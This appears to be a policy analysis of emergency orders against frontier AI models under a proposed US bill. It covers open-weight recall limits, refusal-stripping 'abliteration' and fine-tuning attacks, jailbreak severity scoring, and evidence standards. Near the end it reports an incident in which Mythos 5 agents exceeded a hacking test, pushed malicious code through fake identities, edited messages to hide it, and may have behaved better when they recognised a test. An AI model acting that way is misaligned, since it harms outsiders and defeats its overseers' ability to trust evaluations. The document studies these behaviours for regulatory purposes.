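A high compute threshold spares small companies the paperwork of the bill's reporting duties. It is harder to defend for emergency orders, because a developer has nothing to comply with until the Secretary finds a danger. The FAA does not exempt unsafe aircraft that were cheap to build. Congress could adopt Anthropic's proposed threshold, which is a tenth of the bill's and matches the EU's for systemic risk. It could also drop the compute test for Section 8 and rely on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is already strict.

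### No investigators and no budget

Even for models above the threshold, the Commerce Department might not learn of a danger in time. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including stolen weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers would have to report these even if nobody had been hurt, whereas the EU's reporting duty depends on actual harm. The list does not include newly discovered jailbreaks, though the bill would create a confidential channel for large developers to report catastrophic risks.

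Unlike NHTSA or the European Commission, the Under Secretary could not demand documents or question employees to check a report. The Commerce Department would depend on whatever else the developer volunteered, on outside researchers and on other parts of the government. Employees could use the incident channel, but the bill does not protect them from being fired for it.

The largest developers would also have to hire independent verification organisations, which are private evaluators licensed by the Under Secretary. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the government within 72 hours. The hiring requirement would cover only about five companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. If a smaller developer trained a model above the threshold, no one outside the company would have a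 duty to report such a risk. The bill would also bar states from setting their own rules on developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which might otherwise have filled some of the gaps.

The Under Secretary, whom the Secretary would appoint, would have to write the rules, license the evaluators, read the incident reports and advise on emergency orders, but the bill provides no money for any of this. A separate Obernolte bill, H.R. 9363, would help by writing CAISI into law and authorising funds for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 to 0 in June, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

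## Models whose weights anyone can download

An emergency order under the FRONTIER bill would go to the company that developed the model. That works if the company runs every copy, but once it has published the weights, other people have copies that it can't see or switch off, and withdrawing the model may achieve very little.

### Three withdrawals that left copies behind

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team in Beijing published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on Hugging Face. Company policy required a Deployment Safety Board to test whether each model would produce violent or disturbing content and approve it before release, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The team removed the weights within hours. WizardLM's developers wrote on Hugging Face that they had "accidentally missed" the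 toxicity test and would re-release the models after completing it.

By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a commercial host, had added it to its service and kept inviting people to try it after the withdrawal. The team had published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them. The missed test doesn't show that the model was dangerous, and the copies may have done no harm, since the model was a modified version of another open model, Mixtral 8x22B.

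Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator made by Runway, gave more reason to worry. In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators. They called for legitimate platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download, Fortune (2023) reported. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face eight months later, on 29 August 2024, and called this a "planned deprecation", according to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024). IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) names Civitai as another popular site that had been hosting it. Hugging Face user muhammad-mujtaba-ai told people who relied on the old page to use another one.

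Microsoft withdrew a second model, VibeVoice, in 2025, this time because of how people were using it. The model turns text into long, realistic conversations with up to four speakers. Microsoft's project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), records that the company published the model on 25 August and removed its code on 5 September, after discovering uses that went against the model's stated purpose. Microsoft also removed the weights of a larger version, but a user had copied them the day before, and volunteers restored the deleted code. AEmotion Studio's *vibevoice-models* offers both on Hugging Face, with a notice that Microsoft's original licence still applies.

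AEmotion Studio's page also repeats Microsoft's list of protections: a spoken statement that AI generated the recording, a hidden watermark, and a log of requests for detecting abuse. The page claims that all three are built into the weights. This can hardly be true of the log, because the weights are a file of numbers and can't send Microsoft a record of how people use them on their own computers.

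### Why nobody can act as the certificate holder

Like an aircraft's type certificate holder, the publisher of an open model can design a repair, for example by training a safer version. But it receives no automatic reports from other people's machines and has no list of who has a copy. Download counts can't replace that list, since a company might install a single download on a thousand machines.

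Many copies also differ from the original model. Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face (*Two Loops*, 2026). Some people modify models to remove their safeguards. One popular method, "abliteration", alters the weights so that the model can no longer refuse requests. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024 (Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026). Their uploaders may give only a username, and a repair designed for the original model might not work on the modified versions.

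An aircraft whose certificate holder has gone out of business is easier to deal with than a model anyone can download. The regulator can't turn to the company that would normally design a repair, but it still knows who owns the aircraft, and those owners must obey its directives. The FAA could order them to inspect the aircraft or stop flying it, and an owner could pay another engineering firm to design a repair for the agency to approve.

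The developer of an open model usually still exists and could design a fix, but the regulator doesn't know who needs it. When DeepSeek's app was removed from South Korean app stores, for instance, companies could keep running R1 on their own servers, and the privacy commission had no list of those companies.

### A modified copy under the FRONTIER bill

The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification, copying". The Secretary of Commerce could therefore order a developer to take down a download page. The bill also specifies which other models and people an order covers.

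Unless the order says otherwise, it applies to any model made by changing the named model's weights, whenever it was made and whether by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), compressing the weights or merging them with another model's. It also applies to models trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations, but only if they were developed after the developer received the order. The order applies to earlier models trained this way only if the Secretary names them too.

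The rule on who must obey an order is much narrower. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors. It binds anyone else only if they know about the order and act "in concert or participation" with one of those parties in the restricted activity. American court rules use similar wording for injunctions, and judges generally don't apply that wording to people who act independently.

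Suppose an American developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights in March. A stranger downloads them in April. On 1 June the Secretary orders the developer to stop deploying the model because it could help someone make a pathogen. Two weeks later the stranger fine-tunes the copy so that it no longer refuses requests for that kind of help, and a company in another country starts offering it online.

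The developer must take down its download page. Once Hugging Face knew about the order, it would probably have to stop hosting that page too, because hosting it would help the developer supply the model. The stranger's version is also a covered model, but the stranger has never dealt with the developer, so the order probably doesn't bind them and they couldn't be fined for breaking it. The same is true of the foreign host. Even if the order did bind the host, American officials would probably need help from the host's government to enforce it.

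The Secretary might try to issue the stranger a separate order. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a power over a "frontier developer's" activities, and a frontier developer must have trained a model above the compute threshold. The bill counts later fine-tuning together with the original training run, so on one reading, a stranger who spent a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning has trained a frontier model. But the definition of a developer also refers to training a model "using" that much computing power, and the stranger used almost none. Even on the broader reading, the Secretary would have to identify the stranger. The Secretary couldn't name the host as the developer, because the host has trained nothing.

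The government might still be able to use sanctions or export law against the host, because the bill's ban on using other laws protects a frontier developer's own activities and the host is independent of the developer.

### Hosting sites, cloud providers and business users

Without a way to recall the copies, a regulator could try to make them harder to find, run or use in business.

Hugging Face already removes some models, though inconsistently. It took down several that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported. A legal duty might make removals more consistent, and would probably stop many casual users from finding a model. But hosts would also have to recognise copies under other names, such as WizardLM-2, which OctoAI listed as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". Removals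 would not affect copies on private computers.

Cloud providers could do more about the largest models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, these would take up 1.4 terabytes, so running the model would require at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few individuals own that many, so most would rent them or pay a company to run the model. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point has proposed obligations for such companies. The companies could refuse to run a model that a regulator had identified as dangerous, but foreign ones might not. Smaller models also need far less hardware, and the Canadian company Cohere's North Mini Code runs on a single H100.

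In 2025 the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped both plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), though Kimi K3 revived interest in restrictions. Large American technology companies oppose broad restrictions, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source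 AI race* (2026).

Businesses that use open models are the nearest equivalent to registered aircraft owners, because regulators can usually find them. An article in Just Security suggests making market access depend on safety assessments for all models, including open ones. Another Just Security article proposes testing standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST can't make them binding, but cloud providers and business buyers might adopt them first, and government contracts could then require them, as happened with an earlier NIST guide on protecting sensitive information. The FRONTIER bill would leave states free to regulate companies that use AI.

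Such duties would help if a model gave patients bad medical advice or unfairly rejected job applicants, because a hospital or employer could be made to stop using it. They would do little about a criminal running the model at home.

### Safeguards that survive tampering

Developers can't repair copies of a model after release, so researchers have tried to build in safeguards that other people can't remove. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests has not worked well. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%.

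Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller compliance and for more specific and convincing answers. Every model, including those with extra defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. This shows that someone with the weights can remove a model's refusals without making it much less capable. The models may not have contained any especially dangerous knowledge, though, and those in the main comparison were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

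In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some of the models, they first filtered out documents on biology that could help with either medicine or weapons. More than 90% of documents passed a keyword check and needed no further review. The strictest filter removed all the rest, while a milder one used a classifier to review some of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

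The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. According to O'Brien's summary of the work, the filtered models learned something from this text but still knew much less than the unfiltered one. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

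This is the most promising result so far, but the attack used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, and a well-funded attacker could use far more. The researchers also tested their own defence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while the best defences tested by others last only several hundred. The filtered models were also far smaller than today's best, and the test used harmless questions as a stand-in for real weapons knowledge.

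Even a model trained on filtered data could use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that it found with a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined access to such information with fine-tuning. Filtering would probably be harder to use against hacking, because a model needs to understand how software fails in order to repair it. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't fix a model that people have already downloaded.

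### How much time a recall of a closed model would buy

The best open models are now close behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues wrote that open models tended to be six to twelve months behind. In 2026 Hossain and colleagues put the gap at only several months. A particular dangerous ability could take more or less time than that to reach open models.

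Suppose open models match closed ones after six months, and a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model released on 1 January. An open model would have the same ability around 1 July, so an order on 1 March would keep it out of general use for about four months. If open models caught up in three months, the delay would be only one month. The delay is valuable if defenders can use it. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks may be enough to repair important software, but that developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment take much longer.

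A recall would also stop competitors from collecting more of the model's answers to train their own. American officials have accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models, according to Just Security. But a recall may send users to open models. Kimi K2.7-Code, an earlier Moonshot model with downloadable weights, came out on the day of the order against Claude Fable 5. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that people using common coding tools could switch to such a model by changing a setting. If they ran it themselves, it would have no safety classifier unless they added one.

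Kimi K3 shows that restricting a model can be difficult even before its weights are public. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put it within one generation of the leading American models. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026) says that British and American government testers reported on 23 July that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from helping with offensive hacking. Moonshot published the weights four days later. The testers could warn people about the model but had no power to delay its release. The Chinese government probably could have delayed it, and Lawfare mentions reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open models.

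The AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier US export regulation, restricted where companies could send the weights of advanced models. It exempted publicly available weights, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

### The case for open release

Open weights let researchers outside the largest companies examine and improve models. O'Brien and colleagues published their model weights so that others could study how filtering affects a model. Businesses can also run an open model without sending their data to anyone else, and nobody can suddenly take the model away. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, the people who protested against its retirement could have kept using it. The lack of an off switch protects users against arbitrary orders and unreliable suppliers, though a regulator may see it as a defect.

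Open models can help with security too. In July 2026 Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the logs of an AI agent's attack on its systems, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests. It used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). This is one case, but it shows that safeguards can hinder the people they are meant to protect. Closed developers could avoid the problem by giving trusted defenders models with fewer restrictions. The Decoder argues that an American ban on open models would do little to reduce cyber risks and could create new ones by restricting defenders' access.

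David Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs want the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit from strict limits on open models, so their arguments should be examined carefully, though this doesn't make them wrong.

For most models, the case for open release is strong, because they give attackers little that they can't already get. It is weaker for a model with a new and dangerous ability, since nobody can undo the release if the developer has misjudged the danger. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the government to develop tests for open models that assume their safeguards will fail. Evaluators could remove a model's refusals, fine-tune it on dangerous material and measure what it can then do. If it proved no more dangerous than the open models already available, there would be little safety reason to hold back the weights. The developer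 could at first offer a more dangerous model only as a hosted service, which it could still switch off.

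## What evidence would justify an order against a model

Aviation law, American vehicle law, the EU's AI Act and the FRONTIER bill each set a different test for what officials must prove to restrict an aircraft, a vehicle or a deployed model. Evidence that meets one test can therefore be insufficient under another.

### Four legal tests

| Law | What the authority must find | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|
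| Aviation law | An unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design | None |
| US vehicle law | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety | None |
| EU AI Act | For a new safeguard, "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, after an evaluation; for a restriction, withdrawal or recall, only that it is "necessary and appropriate" | No figure, but a systemic risk must arise from the abilities of the most advanced models |
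| FRONTIER bill | An imminent catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |

None of these tests requires that anyone has already been hurt. They differ mainly in how large the possible harm must be and what must cause it.

A federal appeals court made the vehicle test more specific in 1975, in a case about wheels that had failed on overloaded General Motors pickup trucks. It held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal use, which includes abuse the maker could have foreseen. Whether the number is significant depends on how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety. The same reasoning would make it hard for an AI developer to blame a jailbreak on the user, because developers expect users to try them.

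### The tests applied to three cases

None of these four tests applied to the models in the cases below at the time, so no authority could have used them. But applying the tests to those cases shows which kinds of danger each would catch.

| Test | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok, January 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe condition | Probably met | Met only if abusive images count as a danger | Depends on what the bypass unlocked |
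| Unreasonable risk | Probably met | Met only if abusive images count as a danger | Unclear, with few known failures |
| Serious and substantiated concern | Probably not met | Probably not met | Depends on what the bypass unlocked |
| Imminent catastrophic risk | Not met | Not met | Not met on the public evidence |

GPT-4o fits the aviation test best. The April version exposed all its users to the same fault, a tendency to flatter them, and a chatbot that urges people to act on impulse could clearly endanger someone in a crisis. Users also reported a large number of failures, which is a criterion in vehicle law. However, much weaker models can flatter people too, so the fault would probably not be a systemic risk under EU law.

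The FRONTIER bill would not cover GPT-4o's flattery, partly because it counts only the harm from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 100 suicides in 100 separate conversations, no incident would involve more than one death. The bill was evidently written with weapons and cyberattacks in mind, but a product with hundreds of millions of users can also do a great deal of harm through many separate incidents.

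Many of Grok's edited pictures of women and children were illegal, but air and road safety laws exist to prevent physical injury, so a law for AI would have to specify whether this kind of abuse counts as a danger. Less advanced image generators could make similar pictures, so the EU's test also fits poorly. Indonesia and Malaysia didn't need a safety test, because they objected to the images themselves.

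The case for an order against Fable 5 depends mostly on whether Amazon's bypass also worked on hacking tasks that only the most capable models can do. If it did, all four tests might be met, but nobody has published results on this. The public evidence was about something less alarming. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said they centred on "proofs of concept", short programs showing that a flaw can be exploited, which security teams often use to understand and fix it.

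### What a regulator would have to show

Whatever the legal wording, an order needs evidence on four points.

The fault must be reproducible. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and a screenshot of an answer doesn't show what instructions came before it. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and variants of it, and try it on other companies' models, before the government chooses a response. This is reasonable even in an emergency, because a tester with the right prompt can usually repeat a chatbot's failure within hours, whereas nobody could make a second A320 drop on demand.

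The failure must also come from the model, not just from the way someone has set it up. Testers can check this by changing one part at a time, for example running the same weights with a different system prompt or with the classifiers on and off. If the failure disappears under a new system prompt, as xAI said of Grok's praise for Hitler, an order to change the prompt may be enough. If it persists through every change, the regulator has grounds for an order against the weights.

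When a fault helps attackers, the regulator must show that the model adds risk beyond what other tools already provide, because an attacker can switch to another model. Aviation has no such requirement, since a cracked wing endangers passengers whether or not other aircraft have cracks. The comparison with other models matters less for GPT-4o's flattery, because vulnerable users don't go looking for the most flattering chatbot.

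Finally, the fault must occur often enough to matter, given how bad each failure would be. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a forbidden answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) objects that this rate combines how fully the model complied, how harmful its answer was, how much the attempt cost, and how far the result depended on the settings. A model that gives vague advice half the time could have a higher rate than one that writes a working attack once in a hundred attempts.

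This matters more for agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) scored agents by the severity of what they did and found cases where this would reverse a decision on whether to release a model. A regulator who relied on attack success rates would have approved release in two of these cases. In one, a defence appeared perfect because the automatic check looked only for an email to the attacker's target, but the agent had achieved the same goal another way. In the other, a defence lowered the overall attack success rate but made the worst outcomes worse.

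### The jailbreak severity scale

On 30 June 2026, the day the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It proposed four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models;
- breadth, or how many different attack tasks the technique works on;
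- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill at prompting it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A fuller draft followed within days, which Mitchell (2026) described on 4 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The draft combines the four scores into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can't lower the level afterwards, but they can raise it, for example if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon or if it has revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is level 0 and is not scored further.

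Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw that month, when no other tool could find it, would have received a high capability score. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A rating can therefore become out of date even if the model's behavior stays the same. It can also rise overnight, because a technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it secret and gets the full score once somebody posts it online.

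On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would probably be level 0, since weaker models produced the same results. But that rating would cover only the outputs in Amazon's report. If the technique also worked on harder tasks, the capability gain could be as high as 4. Anthropic had described Amazon's findings as routine defensive work, but the draft makes the exploit in the report harder to dismiss because it lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. A short demonstration may be different from a usable weapon, but the draft doesn't define a precise boundary between them.

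The scale and the FRONTIER bill also measure added risk differently. Anthropic's scale compares a jailbroken model with every widely available tool, including other AI models, while the bill's exemption for public information excludes what other foundation models can provide. Anthropic's comparison is better for deciding whether one order would make people safer today. But once one company releases a model with a dangerous ability, other models with that ability score lower, so several equally dangerous models could each escape action because of the others. The bill's approach avoids this but could let the government suspend one model while equally capable rivals stay online. A regulator could deal with both problems by comparing each model with the rest and, if several have the same serious fault, acting against all of them.

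Anthropic calls the scale an early draft, and it is limited as a basis for government orders. It covers only hacking, not biological weapons or flattery, and it doesn't specify what a government should do at each level. CNAS had published its own four criteria a few days earlier, along with a range of responses: fixing the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, checking users' identities, and cutting off public access. The CNAS criteria also include whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or throughout a long task that an agent carries out on its own. Anthropic's scale has no separate criterion for this.

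A bigger problem is that developers would be grading jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale but point out that companies gain by understating how serious a jailbreak is. They propose an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports. Until it exists, researchers should be able to appeal to an outside expert, and companies should publish how often they overrule that expert.

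Regulators may also never hear of a jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers who join OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons must agree not to share their findings without permission. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 has no such agreement. Several other companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

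### What 10,000 clean tests can rule out

Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times and finds no failures. If the tests are independent, the chance of finding none is 5% when about 3 failures are expected, as with Waymo's miles without a citation. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but can't rule out a rate just under that.

On a service that handles a billion conversations a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 daily failures. To show with the same confidence that the model failed less than once a day, the developer would need to run three billion tests without a failure.

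The figure of 300,000 assumes that the tests resemble ordinary conversations, which safety tests usually don't. If all 10,000 tests were requests for help with a weapon, the limit would apply only to such requests. If one conversation in 100,000 were such a request, there would be 10,000 a day, and the same test result would be consistent with up to three failures a day. A regulator therefore needs to know what the developer tested as well as how many tests it ran.

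Attackers can also try again. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* suggests plotting success against the number of attempts, because a low risk per attempt may not protect a model from someone persistent. If each attempt had an independent 3 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 10,000. A company can make repeated attempts harder by suspending accounts that keep triggering its classifiers.

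A few repeated failures are enough to show that a model has a fault, but no practical number of successful tests can rule the fault out. A law that let a model stay in use only if its developer proved that it never failed would therefore ban every model.

### Users in distress

Figures that OpenAI published in October 2025 seem to show harm on a very large scale. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The service had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people a week. The groups may overlap, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect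 and count.

These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About one American adult in 20 seriously considers suicide in a given year, so many people in crisis would use a service this popular even if it had no effect on them. Some may have come to it for help. The figures are also weak evidence about GPT-4o in particular, because GPT-5 had replaced it as the default model in August.

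Much depends on how the model answers. If a faulty update gave a harmful reply to just 1% of the people who show signs of suicidal planning, it would affect 12,000 people a week.

Comparisons between models would be better evidence. For the same October publication, OpenAI had clinicians rate answers to difficult mental health conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the type of conversation. OpenAI chose the clinicians and the test, and an undesirable answer does not necessarily injure anyone. But unlike the weekly counts, this comparison does point to a fault in the older model.

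A company could learn more from the trials it already runs before an update. If it randomly assigns users to the old or new version, and signs of suicidal planning become more common in one group, the version is the likely cause. If the weekly rate is 0.15% and the regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of one tenth, to 0.165%, the usual formula for comparing two percentages gives about 1.1 million users per group. Each group would be only 0.14% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, but exposing a million people to an update that might harm them is an ethical problem. The company would have to stop the trial as soon as a problem appeared. A regulator could at least require the company to check for these signs in trials it already planned to run.

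### A hard case: Mythos 5 and the fake accounts

On 28 July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Agents running on Claude Mythos 5 had been trying to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network and had begun targeting real people. AISI's *Incident Report* says one agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

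AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. It identified 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35.

With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5's true rate under these conditions is about 11% to 35%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the runs were independent. They were not, since one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

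The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers, left the internet open, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond it. These are good reasons not to apply the 21% to ordinary use, but they don't fully explain the behavior. In other runs, the agent went beyond the challenge even though it had everything it needed to solve it as intended.

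In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the challenge in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In a post the same day, AISI (2026) attributed the incident partly to failures of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

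The evidence is fairly strong that the behavior is reproducible and comes partly from the model. It is unknown whether the behavior occurs often enough outside such tests to justify an order. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also identified the situation as a test more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, a good test result would not show that the fault was gone.

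Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even if the model seemed to think it was in a simulation. That is sensible, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can still hurt real people. But it doesn't follow that the incident justified withdrawing Mythos 5.

Under the aviation test, a regulator could have found an unsafe condition, since every copy of the model had the same weights and the attack failed only because a person was careful. The natural response would have been an operating limit, such as a ban on letting the model work unsupervised with open internet access. Under the FRONTIER bill, the Secretary would have had to show that the behavior could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing in the public reports suggests that the code Mythos 5 submitted could have done damage on that scale, though an attack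 through shared software conceivably could. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, did an estimated $10 billion in damage.

### Evidence that only the developer has

AISI found the Mythos 5 incident itself, but regulators usually have to rely on companies' searches of their own records, which can miss incidents. After other accidents in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.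 The company deserves credit for publishing this, but it might not have found the fourth incident if an outsider had not asked for the records.

A regulator should give little weight to a company's statement that it has found no evidence of danger if the company's methods would probably have missed the danger.

### The cost of each mistake

A regulator can err by withdrawing a model that was safe enough or by leaving a dangerous one in use. People notice the harm from a wrongful withdrawal immediately, as Anthropic's customers did in June. The harm from leaving a dangerous model online may stay hidden until an attack, which can't be undone, or may be spread over thousands of private conversations.

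The evidence needed depends on how the cost of the order compares with the harm it would prevent. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm the order would prevent in that case and *C* the cost of the order, then the order is worth making if *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. Suppose a week's suspension would cost $500 million and, if the danger is real, prevent an attack doing $10 billion in damage. The regulator should order the suspension if the danger is more than 5% likely to be real.

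If nine attackers in ten would use another model, the order would prevent only about $1 billion in damage, and the probability would have to exceed 50% to justify the order. The same threshold would apply if attackers had no alternative but the suspension lasted ten weeks and cost $5 billion. Nobody can estimate such sums precisely for a real model, and the calculation leaves out losses that are hard to price, such as a user's grief or a company's new reluctance to report its own faults. Even so, it shows why a regulator can reasonably impose a brief suspension or a narrow restriction on weak evidence, but should need much stronger evidence for a long withdrawal.

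The law must also settle who has to prove what. In aviation, the manufacturer has to show that a new design is safe before it can carry passengers. After that, the regulator has to find an unsafe condition before it can issue a directive. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes a similar burden for AI developers, borrowed from aviation, nuclear energy and other industries. Before deploying a model, the company would present a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. American law requires no such proof, so a regulator may have to prove that a deployed model is dangerous even though nobody was ever required to show that it was safe.

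There is a good argument for moving part of the burden of proof to the developer, because it has the weights, the logs and the engineers, and can run in a day tests that might take a government months. Under a fair division, the regulator could issue a short order by showing that a fault is reproducible and could cause serious harm. To end the order, the developer would have to show that its fix works or that the model adds little risk. It should not have to prove that the model can never fail, since testing cannot prove this.

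The government should have to produce its evidence of danger first, and more evidence each time it extends an order. If the developer had to disprove the danger from the start, an official could shut down a company he disliked just by alleging that its model was dangerous.

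## Ways to fix a deployed model without withdrawing it

A regulator with strong evidence of a fault does not always need to take the model offline. A developer that hosts its own model can change almost every part of the service, and can often disable the dangerous part while the rest keeps running.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the options into five groups: limits on who may use a model, on how often they may use it, on its abilities or features, and on its uses, with shutdown as the last resort. It borrows a distinction from cybersecurity between containment, which stops a problem from spreading, and remediation, which removes its cause. For example, if someone is using a model to design a pathogen, suspending their account contains the problem, while changing the model so that it won't help anyone do this remedies it. The list applies only where the developer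 controls access, because developers largely can't enforce such restrictions once the weights are public.

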